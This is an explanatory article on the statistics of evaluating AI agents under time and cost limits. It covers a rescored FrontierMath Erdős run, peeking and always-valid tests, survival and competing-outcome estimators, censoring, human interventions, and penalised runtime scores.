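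OpenAI had not published prices for one of the five models, GPT-6 Astra, so the harness calculated its costs using an older model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt and counted only the solutions that cost no more than $300.

Astra had solved three conjectures, at a cost of $218, $247 and $405. The last one no longer counted, which left 2 out of 68, or 3%. The other four models solved none. The same run gives Astra's score under other limits as well:

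| Limit per problem | Solved by GPT-6 Astra | Solved by each of the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0 | 0 |
| $300 | 2 | 0 |
| $500 | 3 | unknown |

With a limit of $200 per problem, Astra would have tied for last place with everyone else. With $500, it would have solved one more conjecture, but the table can't show how large its lead would have been, because the other models were limited to $300. If the pricing mistake had gone the other way and the harness had stopped Astra's attempts at $150, no recalculation could have produced its score at $300.

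In the run reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the unsuccessful attempts ran out of money long before the 72-hour limit, so raising that limit alone would not have helped. The two solutions that counted took 15 and 16 hours.

Even rescoring a run at a lower limit can mislead, because the agent may have planned for a larger budget. Astra's budget tool used the wrong prices, so when the agent had spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. The agent planned its work around those figures. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it might have acted differently if it had known the true amount. They accepted this flaw because they would otherwise have had to discard the run.

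The worry is reasonable, given how Claude models paced themselves in the tests by Cole and colleagues. An agent told it has four hours may choose a simpler approach or write up its result sooner than one told it has twelve. Rescoring a twelve-hour run at four hours would probably make the agent look worse than it is under a real four-hour limit. The error could also go the other way, because an agent with less time may skip a check it would otherwise have made. The only way to measure the difference is to rerun some of the tasks under the shorter limit and compare the results with the rescored ones.

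### More time per attempt or more attempts?

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Erdős benchmark, also made further attempts with Astra. Across all of them, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures, compared with two in the official run. The difference cannot be attributed to a higher limit alone, because the extra attempts not only had larger budgets but also varied the agent's set-up and gave most problems several tries. Epoch AI stresses that the five do not count as a benchmark score. The computing for them cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

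Adamczewski and Bloom report what each solution cost:

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of a solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so nothing suggests that repeating the $300 attempts would have solved any of them. A larger budget didn't guarantee a solution either, because two of the three attempts failed on each of problems 548 and 571. Chance also had a large effect on cost, even for problem 74, which the agent solved in every attempt. The most expensive solution to that problem cost almost six times as much as the cheapest.

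Repetition and extra time work differently. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A longer limit raises *p*, and more attempts raise *k*. If the limit is too short for anyone to finish the task, *p* is zero and more attempts won't help.

Suppose an evaluator can run agent B for twelve hours per task. A single twelve-hour run passes 70% of the time. The evaluator could instead split that time into six two-hour runs. If B has a 20% chance of passing any task within two hours, at least one of the six runs will pass in 74% of cases, slightly more than with the long run. But the 20% might also mean that B always passes an easy fifth of the tasks within two hours and never passes the rest. In that case, six attempts would still solve only 20% of the tasks. The average pass rate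 for two-hour runs is the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs several attempts at each task to tell them apart.

Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt. This is easy for a Lean proof, because a program can check it. But a company that receives six versions of a market analysis may have no reliable way to identify the good one, so a high chance that at least one is right may be of little use.

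Most of the Erdős problems remained unsolved under both approaches. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved ones, between two and five each, and none succeeded. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra had failed at least 12 of those 17 in every attempt from the summer. The new proofs came from a separate effort, so they don't show how Astra would have done with a higher limit.

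The difference between long and repeated attempts also affects comparisons with people. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared AI agents and human experts on the same seven machine-learning research tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts with two hours per task, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. Those 32 hours could be split across several attempts, so the result doesn't show how either group would have scored in a single 32-hour attempt.

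The agents in RE-Bench are now two years old, and the point at which people overtake agents has probably moved. The newer budget experiments can't show where it is now, because AISI sets its budgets in tokens, which have no human equivalent, and Epoch AI deliberately chose problems that no person had solved.

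## Why do early checks mislead when runs take different lengths of time?

When runs are long, evaluators are tempted to compare the agents before the batch is complete. If one agent is well ahead after two hours, waiting another ten can look like a waste of money. Statisticians call this early comparison an interim look, and people who run experiments on websites call it peeking.

Checking results before all runs have finished can mislead in two unrelated ways. An evaluator who tests the results repeatedly may stop at a difference that is due only to chance. Early results also come mostly from fast runs, so even a single check can favour the wrong agent. Good remedies exist for repeated testing, but they don't correct the bias towards fast runs.

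### How repeated tests produce false alarms

Suppose two agents are equally good and every run gives its result immediately. One agent will usually be slightly ahead by luck. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the agents are equally good. An evaluator who compares them once, at the end, and declares a winner only if the p-value is below 0.05 will wrongly declare one about 5% of the time.

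Now suppose that the evaluator tests after every 20 runs and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. Each look gives a lucky streak another chance to cross the line, and the evaluator never finds out whether the streak would have faded. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* lists the error rates for equally spaced looks at two treatments that do not differ:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
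|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five separate experiments, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Checking one growing set of results five times gives a lower rate because each check shares data with the one before. The rate still rises with each check, and it would reach 100% if the evaluator could keep checking forever.

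*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which gives guidance for medical trials, has a different error rate for five looks, about 19%. That is probably a slip, since 19% is the table's figure for ten looks. The statistician Klim McPherson also found a rate of nearly 20% for ten looks in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

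In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of programming tasks. The pass rate from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. A lead of two or three points can therefore be noise, and an evaluator who checks every hour has many chances to see one.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. Statisticians call this a group sequential test. McPherson calculated that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

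### A test that allows a look at any time

Someone watching a live dashboard can't say in advance how often they will look. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh developed a test for this situation in *Always Valid Inference* (2015). They were working on a commercial platform for A/B tests, which show each visitor one of two versions of a web page at random and compare the results.

If there is no real difference, an ordinary p-value *p*ₙ, calculated after a fixed number *n* of results, satisfies

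P(*p*ₙ ≤ *s*) ≤ *s* for every *s* between 0 and 1.

An always-valid p-value satisfies the same condition at whatever moment *T* the user stops, even if the user chose that moment because of the results so far:

P(*p*_T ≤ *s*) ≤ *s*.

To build one, Johari and colleagues use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses. In a simplified version for agents, an evaluator gives agents A and B the same tasks and ignores those that both pass or both fail. If the agents are equally good, B has a 50% chance of winning each remaining task. The rival hypothesis is that B has a 75% chance.

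1. The evaluator starts with a score of 1.
2. When B wins a task, the evaluator multiplies the score by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. When A wins, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5.
3. If the score ever reaches 20, which is 1/0.05, the evaluator declares a difference.

If the agents are equal, the two multipliers are equally likely and their average is 1. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and can't go into debt still has $1 on average, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. If more than one gambler in 20 reached $20, the average would exceed $1. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks. In this version, B would need eight wins in a row from the start to reach the threshold.

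The figure of three quarters was an arbitrary guess. Johari and colleagues instead average the ratio over many possible differences θ, with weights given by a distribution *H*:

Λₙ = ∫ [P(first *n* results if the difference is θ) / P(first *n* results if it is 0)] d*H*(θ).

An average of fair games is also a fair game, so the same argument applies. The user declares a difference when Λ reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate they will accept. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest value Λ has reached so far.

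Johari and colleagues applied the always-valid test to data from more than 40,000 past experiments and compared it with a fixed test planned with the right effect size. The always-valid test sometimes finished earlier but could need two to three times as many observations. It typically needed fewer observations than the fixed test when they assumed that the planner had misjudged the effect by 30% or 50%. According to Spotify's glossary entry *peeking problem*, planned looks are better at detecting real differences if the maximum sample size is known. Most evaluators know how many runs they can pay for, so a few planned looks will often suit them better.

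Both approaches assume that a result doesn't change once the evaluator has counted it.

### Why one look can pick the wrong agent

In the running example, agents A and B each make 100 runs, which all start at the same time. The table compares the agents under two ways of treating unfinished runs and gives the ordinary two-sided p-value for each difference.

| Time | Unfinished count as failures, A against B | p-value | Finished only, A against B | p-value |
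|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40% against 20% | 0.002 | 57% against 80% | 0.04 |
| 4 hours | 50% against 45% | 0.48 | 50% against 82% | 0.0001 |
| 12 hours | 50% against 70% | 0.004 | 50% against 70% | 0.004 |

At two hours, a single test shows a statistically significant lead for A under one rule and for B under the other, even though nobody has tested repeatedly.

Counting unfinished runs as failures at two hours would have led an evaluator interested in eventual success to pick A, which ends 20 points behind B. The success rate among finished runs favours B here, but it would have favoured A if B's failures had tended to finish first.

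More runs would make the misleading early result look more certain. With 10,000 runs per agent, A would still lead by about 40% to 20% at two hours, and the p-value would be much smaller. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but the fast runs would still finish first.

An always-valid test has the same problem. For two success rates, Johari and colleagues use an approximation based on the observed difference *d* and its estimated variance *V*. If the weights *H* form a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, the average likelihood ratio is

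Λ = √(*V* / (*V* + τ²)) × exp(τ²*d*² / (2*V*(*V* + τ²))).

At two hours, *d* is 0.20 and *V* is 0.004. With τ set to 0.20, Λ is about 28, which exceeds the threshold of 20, so the evaluator would stop and declare A better. In the final results, the difference is again 0.20, but in B's favour. *V* is slightly larger, and Λ is only about 16. An evaluator who waited would see B ahead but would not quite have enough evidence to declare a difference.

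The test at two hours correctly limits false alarms about success within two hours, but not about eventual success. Suppose two agents both eventually succeed in half of their runs, but one is much slower. With enough runs, an evaluator who tests the two-hour results will almost always declare the faster agent better, so the false-alarm rate for eventual success approaches 100%.

Bayesian tests don't solve this either. They start with prior odds that a difference exists and update them as results come in. *Peeking at A/B tests* describes a proof that stopping these tests early doesn't change the share of their discoveries that are false, provided that the user includes all the data available when they stop. But if those data measure success within two hours, the test's result is also limited to success within two hours.

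Spotify ran into a related problem with measurements that change over time, which *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) calls the "peeking problem 2.0". If a user listens for 15 minutes on the first day of an experiment, 10 on the second and 12 on the third, an analyst who uses the average so far records 15, then 12.5, then 12.3. A standard sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks, treats each of these values as final.

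Spotify simulated experiments in which the two groups did not differ, with up to 20 measurements per user. Standard sequential tests on the running averages of these measurements gave more false positives than the intended 5%, and the excess grew with the number of measurements. The excess was smaller when a user's successive measurements were similar, because each new one then changed the average less. When there is a real effect, the checks also measure different versions of it. The first check measures the effect on the first day, while later checks mix the effects of several days in proportions that depend on when users joined.

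A run's score can also change after the analyst has counted it, for example from a failure at two hours to a pass at five. A user's average can move up or down, but an unfinished run counted as zero can only stay at zero or become a pass. Slow agents have more unfinished runs at an early check, so the comparison is biased towards the fast agent.

### Counting only runs that are old enough

The runs in a large batch rarely all start at the same time. Suppose an evaluator inspects a live batch of 100 runs by agent B, 40 of which started 12 hours ago and 60 of which started 2 hours ago.

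| Started | Runs | Passed | Ended with a wrong result | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours ago | 40 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 hours ago | 60 | 12 | 3 | 45 |
| Whole batch | 100 | 40 | 15 | 45 |

B's success rate is 40% if unfinished runs count as failures, and 73% (40 out of 55) if they are left out. Among the runs that have had the full 12 hours, the rate is 70% (28 out of 40), which is B's true rate.

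The 73% is close to the truth only because of the mix of old and young runs. With other mixes, the first two rates change although the agent is the same:

| Runs that started 12 hours ago | Runs that started 2 hours ago | Unfinished count as failures | Finished only | Only runs 12 hours old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 40 | 60 | 40% | 73% | 70% |
| 20 | 80 | 30% | 75% | 70% |
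| 0 | 100 | 20% | 80% | no estimate yet |

The last column follows an age rule. To estimate success within *w* hours, the evaluator counts only runs that started at least *w* hours ago, and counts a pass only if it came within *w* hours of that run's start:

success within *w* ≈ (runs at least *w* hours old that passed within *w*) / (all runs at least *w* hours old).

The estimate has to exclude the 15 young runs that have already ended, even the 12 that passed. The evaluator knows these results only because the runs were fast, and including them would bring back the 73% figure. The age rule avoids this by selecting runs by start time, which has nothing to do with how long they take.

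The estimate can still be wrong if the early runs differ from the later ones. If the harness starts with the easy tasks, the oldest runs will be the easiest, and the estimate will be too high. Starting the tasks in random order prevents this. When the evaluator compares two agents, mixing their start times also keeps a busy hour on the servers from affecting only one agent.

Spotify uses the same rule in what it calls cohort-based metrics, such as average minutes played during the first seven days after a user joins. The analyst leaves out anyone who joined less than seven days ago and ignores what the others did after their seventh day. Each user then enters the analysis once, with a value that no longer changes. Spotify reports that these metrics avoid the second peeking problem it describes.

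An evaluator can combine the age rule with an always-valid test. Each run enters the comparison when it is 12 hours old, as a pass or a failure, and its result for that window is final. The evaluator can then check the comparison as often as they like without the early results favouring the faster agent.

The age rule reduces precision. With 40 runs, the 95% margin of error around 70% is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 9 if there were 100 runs. Estimators that also use the younger runs can recover some of that precision.

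It also delays results, because the evaluator has no 12-hour result until the first runs are 12 hours old. If runs start at a steady rate, the share of started runs that are at least *w* hours old is 1 − *w*/*t*, where *t* is the number of hours since the first launch. For a batch that takes 24 hours to launch, the share that are at least 12 hours old is one third after 18 hours and one half after 24. The last 12-hour result arrives after 36 hours.

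The evaluator can apply the rule to a shorter window in the meantime. In the live batch, all 100 runs are at least two hours old. In their first two hours, the older group had 8 passes and the younger group had 12, so the evaluator could report 20% success within two hours, based on 100 runs, and 70% within twelve hours, based on 40. But testing for differences at several windows makes a false positive more likely, so Spotify advises correcting for the number of tests, which makes each test less sensitive.

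### Predicting late results in advertising

Advertisers face a similar delay but often can't wait it out. They want to know the conversion rate, which is the share of people who buy something after seeing or clicking on an advertisement. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Chapelle notes that a purchase can happen up to a month after the advertisement. An advertiser who counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a failure will underestimate the conversion rate, especially for new advertisements.

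The finished-only rate is useless here because people who decide not to buy don't announce it. Every known outcome is a purchase, so the rate is always 100%. Agents end some of their unsuccessful runs themselves, so their finished-only rate includes some failures.

Chapelle adds a second model that predicts how long purchases take. Once someone has gone longer than the predicted delay without buying, the advertiser can treat them as a non-buyer, but before then it's too early to tell. *Display advertising* (2017) describes the method as a mixture model, meaning that the people who haven't bought include both those who never will and those who will buy later.

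Let *p* be the probability that someone eventually buys, and let *S*(*e*) be the share of eventual buyers who take longer than time *e*. For someone who has not bought by time *e*, the probability of a later purchase is

*pS*(*e*) / (1 − *p* + *pS*(*e*)).

Suppose that 10% of people eventually buy and that half of those do so within a week. Someone who hasn't bought after a week still has a 5.3% chance of buying later (0.05/0.95). If only 5% of buyers take longer than four weeks, the chance after four weeks is about 0.6%. The advertiser can use these probabilities for recent data instead of treating the outcomes as known.

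Chapelle tested the method on records of real advertising traffic and found it effective. But it depends on a good model of the delays, which advertisers can learn from many earlier purchases. Someone testing a new agent has little such history. An evaluator who relied on running times from an older agent could give up on unfinished runs too soon if the new agent works more slowly.

### Late results after an early decision

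Medical trials raise the further problem of what to do when the result seems clear but some outcomes are still pending. Hampson and Jennison's *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (2013) covers trials that measure each patient's response at a fixed time after treatment. At an interim look, only patients who joined early enough have results, so these trials have an age rule built in. Patients who have started treatment but have no result yet are "in the pipeline".

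In one example, doctors measure each patient's cholesterol after four weeks, so at each check about 16 patients have enrolled but don't yet have results. The researchers plan to stop recruiting if the test statistic, which measures the size of the difference relative to chance variation, is above 2.3. It reaches 2.4, so they stop. When the remaining results arrive, it falls to 2.1. The rules of a standard group sequential test don't make clear whether the researchers can still claim a positive result.

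The number of unfinished cases at an early check can be large. When the monitoring board of a stroke trial that measured recovery after 90 days recommended closing recruitment, the trial had responses from 140 patients and incomplete records for another 89.

Hampson and Jennison separate the decision to stop recruiting from the decision about the treatment. When the interim result crosses a boundary, the researchers stop recruiting but wait for the results of patients already in the trial. They then compare the complete results with another threshold, also set in advance. Hampson and Jennison choose the boundaries and thresholds together to keep the overall false-positive rate at the planned level.

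Late results rarely reverse the outcome under this plan. In a three-stage design based on the cholesterol trial, the probability of a reversal never exceeded about 1%. Reversals are much more common when the interim result has only just reached the boundary. Hampson and Jennison calculated the probabilities for a two-stage trial in which the delay is 30% of the time needed to recruit everyone. If the treatment has no effect but the interim result is exactly on the upper boundary, the late results prevent a false claim in 54% of cases. If the treatment has the effect the trial was designed to detect, they wrongly overturn a positive result in only 4%.

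Delayed results also limit how much early checks can reduce the number of patients needed, because the trial has already recruited many of them by the time the first results arrive. With immediate results, a design with three analyses needs 29.6% fewer patients on average than a trial of fixed size. When the delay is a tenth of the recruitment time, the reduction is about 22%, and when the delay is a quarter, the reduction has fallen by roughly half. *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential Trials for Repeated Measurements* (Baayen, Blanche and colleagues) notes that statistical methods for delayed outcomes are less well established than those for immediate ones.

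For agents, the corresponding ratio is the length of the observation window divided by the time over which the evaluator starts the runs. If the window is 12 hours and the evaluator starts the runs over 24 hours, the ratio is one half, so an early check would prevent few runs from starting. If all the runs start together, an early check can't prevent any.

An evaluator can, however, stop the runs in progress to save the cost of finishing them. In the live batch, the evaluator would stop the 45 unfinished runs and base the result on the 40 old ones, but would still have to leave out the 15 young runs that had already ended. Stopping runs early also means losing the late results that could be used to check the early result. That check is most useful when the early result has only just crossed the boundary.

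## Can unfinished runs be used in the estimate?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that uses the partial information in unfinished runs. According to *SATzilla* (2011), a paper on choosing between programs that solve logic problems, survival analysis grew out of actuaries' attempts to estimate lifespans from data that included people who were still alive.

In the live batch of agent B's runs, an evaluator following the age rule estimates success within 12 hours from the 40 old runs and leaves out the 60 that are only 2 hours old. With survival analysis, the evaluator can use all 100 runs for the first two hours and the 40 old runs for the remaining ten.

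### The hazard and the Kaplan-Meier product

The evaluator divides time into intervals. For each interval, they take the runs still going at its start and calculate the share that end during it. This share estimates the hazard, which is the probability that a run ends in an interval if it hasn't ended before.

*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains the next step with an example of 100 patients. Five die in the first year, so 95% survive it. Ten of the remaining 95 die in the second year, so 89.5% of those 95 survive it. Multiplying the two percentages gives 85%, which matches a direct count of the 85 patients still alive.

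The multiplication becomes useful when the researchers have watched some patients for only one year. Those patients count towards the first percentage and not the second. The general formula, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, is

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ) over all event times *t*ⱼ up to *t*,

where *d*ⱼ is the number of events at time *t*ⱼ and *n*ⱼ is the number of cases under observation just before it that have not yet had the event.

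For agent B, the event is the end of a run, whatever its result. In the live batch, 25 of the 100 runs end within two hours, so 75% are still going. Of these 75 runs, 45 are only two hours old, so they leave the count at this point. The other 30 are old runs, and 18 of them are still going after four hours. The estimated share of runs still going at four hours is therefore 0.75 × 18/30, or 45%. This matches the complete data for B, in which 45 of 100 runs were unfinished at four hours.

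### Why a wrong result differs from an unfinished run

An evaluator mostly wants to know when runs pass, so it is tempting to make passing the event and to treat every other run as unobserved from the moment it leaves the count. The evaluator would then handle a run that ended with a wrong result like one that they stopped watching. B's 100 complete runs show what goes wrong:

| Interval | Still going at the start | Passed | Ended with a wrong result |
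|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 hours | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 to 12 hours | 45 | 25 | 20 |

If the passes in each interval come before the wrong results, the estimated success rate after 12 hours is

1 − (80/100)(50/75)(20/45) ≈ 76%.

The true figure is 70%, and no run in this table is unfinished. If the wrong results come first in each interval, the same method gives 100%. With exact finishing times, the estimate would fall between the two.

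The estimate is too high because the method assumes that runs removed from the count would later have passed as often as the runs that remain. That is reasonable for a run the evaluator stopped watching, but not for a run that has delivered a wrong result, because that run is over and can no longer pass. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* describes the same mistake in registries of hip implants. A patient who has died can't need a replacement implant, so researchers overestimate how often implants need replacing if they treat patients who died as if they had only stopped being observed. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that people have interpreted such estimates as probabilities in an ideal world where the other event doesn't exist. For B, this would be a world in which the agent never delivers a wrong result and keeps working instead.

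Statisticians call a pass and a wrong result competing outcomes, because each rules out the other. Ignoring this also distorts comparisons between agents. With passes placed first, the method gives 60% for agent A instead of the true 50%, and B's lead over A shrinks from 20 points to 16.

*Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-outcomes analysis when more than 10% of cases end in the competing event, or when at least as many cases end in it as in the event of interest. Agent B gives a wrong result in 30% of its runs and agent A in 50%, so both are well above the 10% threshold.

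### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

The Aalen-Johansen estimator handles competing outcomes in two steps, which Satagopan and colleagues set out for medical data. The evaluator first calculates the share of runs still going, *S*, counting both passes and wrong results as endings. For each interval, they then multiply the share still going at its start by the share of those runs that pass during it. The success rate by time *t* is the sum of these products:

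*F*(*t*) = sum of *S*(*t*ⱼ₋₁) × (passes at *t*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ) over all times *t*ⱼ up to *t*.

For the live batch, the calculation looks like this:

| Interval | Runs observed from the start of the interval | Passed | Wrong result | Estimated share still going at the start | Added to the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 hours | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 30 | 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
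| 4 to 12 hours | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Written out in full, the success rate within 12 hours is

0.20 + 0.75(10/30) + 0.75(18/30)(10/18) = 0.70.

This is B's true rate, and all 100 runs contributed to it. The running total also gives the success-by-time curve: 20% after two hours, 45% after four and 70% after twelve. The same calculation for wrong results gives 5%, 10% and 30%. The final figures, 70% and 30%, add up to 100%, as they should once every run has ended.

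Adding the 60 young runs to the 40 old ones reduces the 95% margin of error at 12 hours only slightly, from about 14 percentage points to about 13, because the young runs add information only about the first two hours. If they had been four hours old, the margin would have been about 12. The young runs help much more with the early part of the curve. At two hours, they reduce the margin from about 12 points to about 8.

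### Where the curve has to stop

If the evaluator stops all of B's runs at four hours, the estimator gives 45% at four hours and no value at twelve hours, so the range stays at 45% to 90%.

Extending the curve means guessing how the unfinished runs will end. Between the second and fourth hour, five of B's runs passed for every one that ended with a wrong result. If that ratio held for the 45 runs still going, B's final success rate would be about 83%. Its true rate is 70%, because the slow runs fail more often.

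The last part of a curve can also be based on very few cases. Satagopan and colleagues followed 755 patients with a rare inherited anaemia, some of whom developed a cancer of the blood. At 498 months, only 11 patients were still under observation without a diagnosis. A single new diagnosis among them lowered the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still free of the cancer from 41.2% to 37.5%. Printing the number of runs still under observation at each point on the curve lets readers see where the estimate depends on only a few.

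### When somebody stops the runs that look bad

After two hours in the live batch, the 30 old runs represent the 45 young ones that have left the count. This is fair because the young runs left only because they started later. A time limit that applies equally to every run doesn't bias the estimate either, up to the limit. But if the reason for stopping a run is related to how it would have ended, which statisticians call informative censoring, the remaining runs are no longer typical.

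Suppose all of B's runs start together and 75 are still running after two hours. If none were stopped, 50 of them would pass and 25 would fail. To save money, an operator stops 15 and lets the other 60 finish. If the operator picks the 15 at random, those runs would typically include 10 future passes and 5 future failures, so 40 of the remaining 60 would pass. If the operator instead picks 15 runs that are repeating the same steps and would all have failed, 50 of the remaining 60 would pass.

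| How the operator chose the 15 runs | Aalen-Johansen, stopped runs unobserved | Stopped runs count as failures | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Only hopeless ones | 82.5% | 70% | 70% |

Each treatment is right in only one of the two cases, and the evaluator can't tell from the results which case applies. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* makes a similar point about competing causes of death. When a patient dies of one cause, researchers can't observe when the other would have been fatal, so they can't test whether the two are independent. An evaluator therefore needs a record of who or what stopped each run, and why.

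Automatic limits can also be informative. If a harness stops runs after a fixed number of tokens but the evaluator plots success against hours, runs that use tokens quickly disappear early. These may be the runs more likely to fail, since wrong attempts used far more tokens than correct ones in some of the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Plotting success against tokens avoids the problem because every run that reaches the limit then stops at the same point on the axis. If limits differ by task, as in Terminal-Bench, each group of tasks with the same limit needs its own curve. Otherwise the late part of the curve describes only the tasks with the longest limits.

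The most reliable remedy is to choose at random which runs to continue. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) considers a company whose employees use agents and sometimes stop them before they succeed. The company can continue only some of the stopped runs in a sealed-off environment, so it picks them at random with known probabilities and weights each picked run by 1 divided by its probability of being picked.

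For agent B, an evaluator could continue a random 15 of the 75 runs unfinished at two hours and stop the other 60. Each continued run represents five unfinished runs, so if 10 of the 15 pass, the estimated number of passes is 20 + 10 × 5, or 70 out of 100. The evaluator avoids finishing 60 runs, but the estimate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Every unfinished run, even one that looks hopeless, must have some chance of being selected to continue, because otherwise no run in the sample represents it.

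Maor Lotan and colleagues use the weights for a different purpose. Before each task, their method predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions the agent will need to succeed. The bound is meant to hold in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. They tested the method on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction-following tasks. Its bounds were tighter than those from an existing method they had adapted to stopped runs, and they held at a rate closer to the target.

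### When a person helps

People also step in to rescue runs. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an agent-based classifier judged how coding agents had done on tasks from the company's researchers. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't show how long the agents ran or when people intervened.

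Suppose a person steps in after two hours on 25 of B's 75 unfinished runs because they look stuck. Of the other 50, 40 pass and 10 fail. Of the 25 that get help, 18 pass, whereas only 10 would have passed without it. The evaluator can treat the helped runs in three ways:

- Counting them like any others gives a success rate of 78%. This is the right figure for a team that will always have somebody available to help.
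- Treating them as unobserved from the moment of the intervention gives 0.20 + 0.75(40/50), or 80%. This assumes that the stuck runs would have done as well as the rest.
- Treating the intervention as a third competing outcome gives 60% passed without help, 15% ended with a wrong result without help, and 25% needed a person.

B's success rate would have been 70% if nobody had stepped in, and none of the three methods recovers that figure. The third at least describes what happened without guesswork. It also distinguishes an agent that works alone from one that needs watching, which a plain success rate would not do.

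The choice matters a great deal at the rate OpenAI reports. If an agent succeeds in 60% of its tasks and more than half of those successes involve an intervention, it succeeds without one in less than 30% of its tasks. That share might be higher if people didn't intervene, because some of the runs they helped would probably have succeeded anyway. People may step in to save time or because they have changed their minds about what they want.

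### Restricted mean time

A success-by-time curve shows more than a single number, but a leaderboard needs a number to sort by. The average time to success won't do, because some runs never succeed. The restricted mean time solves this by setting a horizon τ and counting every run that has not passed by then as having taken exactly τ. It equals the area above the success-by-time curve up to the horizon:

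restricted mean = ∫₀^τ (1 − *F*(*t*)) d*t*.

If the passes in the example are spread evenly within each interval, A's restricted mean over four hours is 2.7 hours and B's is about 3.2, so A is ahead. Over 12 hours, B is slightly ahead, with a mean of just under 6.6 hours to A's 6.7. B's lead is this small, despite a final success rate 20 points higher, because A's early passes lower its restricted mean.

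### PAR10 and the size of the penalty

Researchers who study solvers, programs that search for the answer to a logic or optimisation problem, have dealt with capped runs for many years. They often use a penalised average runtime, or PAR. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a method for tuning solvers automatically, defines it as the mean running time when each unsuccessful run counts as a multiple of the limit:

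PAR-*k* = (total time of successful runs + *k* × limit × number of unsuccessful runs) / number of runs.

Penalized average runtime (PAR) includes unfinished runs by counting each one as *k* times the time limit. With *k* = 1, PAR is the same as the restricted mean. A larger *k* makes an unsuccessful run count for more than a slow success, and with *k* = 10 the measure is called PAR10. *ParamILS* reports that choosing settings by median time produced solvers that timed out on a large minority of problems, because the median doesn't reflect those timeouts.

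Solvers of this kind either find a correct answer or run out of time. Agents can also deliver wrong results, so an evaluator has to decide what those cost. The following table counts them like time-outs:

| Limit | *k* = 1, A against B | *k* = 10, A against B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2.7 against 3.2 hours | 20.7 against 23.0 hours |
| 8 hours | 4.7 against 5.1 hours | 40.7 against 35.7 hours |
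| 12 hours | 6.7 against 6.6 hours | 60.7 against 39.0 hours |

A lower score is better. With an eight-hour limit, A scores better if the penalty factor *k* is 1 and B scores better if *k* is 10, although the runs are the same. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022) object in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* that the penalty factor is arbitrary. A major solver competition used 2 in 2021, while *ParamILS* used 10.

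A penalised score can also improve just because the limit is longer. Suppose five runs take one hour each and five take five hours each. With a four-hour limit, each of the longer runs counts as 40 hours, so the PAR10 score is (5 + 5 × 40)/10, or 20.5 hours. With a six-hour limit, all ten runs finish and the score is 3 hours. PAR10 scores from tests with different limits are therefore hard to compare. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) warns that the scores also vary drastically from one set of problems to another.

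The factor doesn't always affect the ranking. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compared three methods on 240 problems with a 300-second limit and found the same order with factors of 1, 2 and 10. The methods solved 213, 175 and 89 problems, so the gaps were wide. Evaluators can easily make the same check, which is most useful when two agents' results are close.

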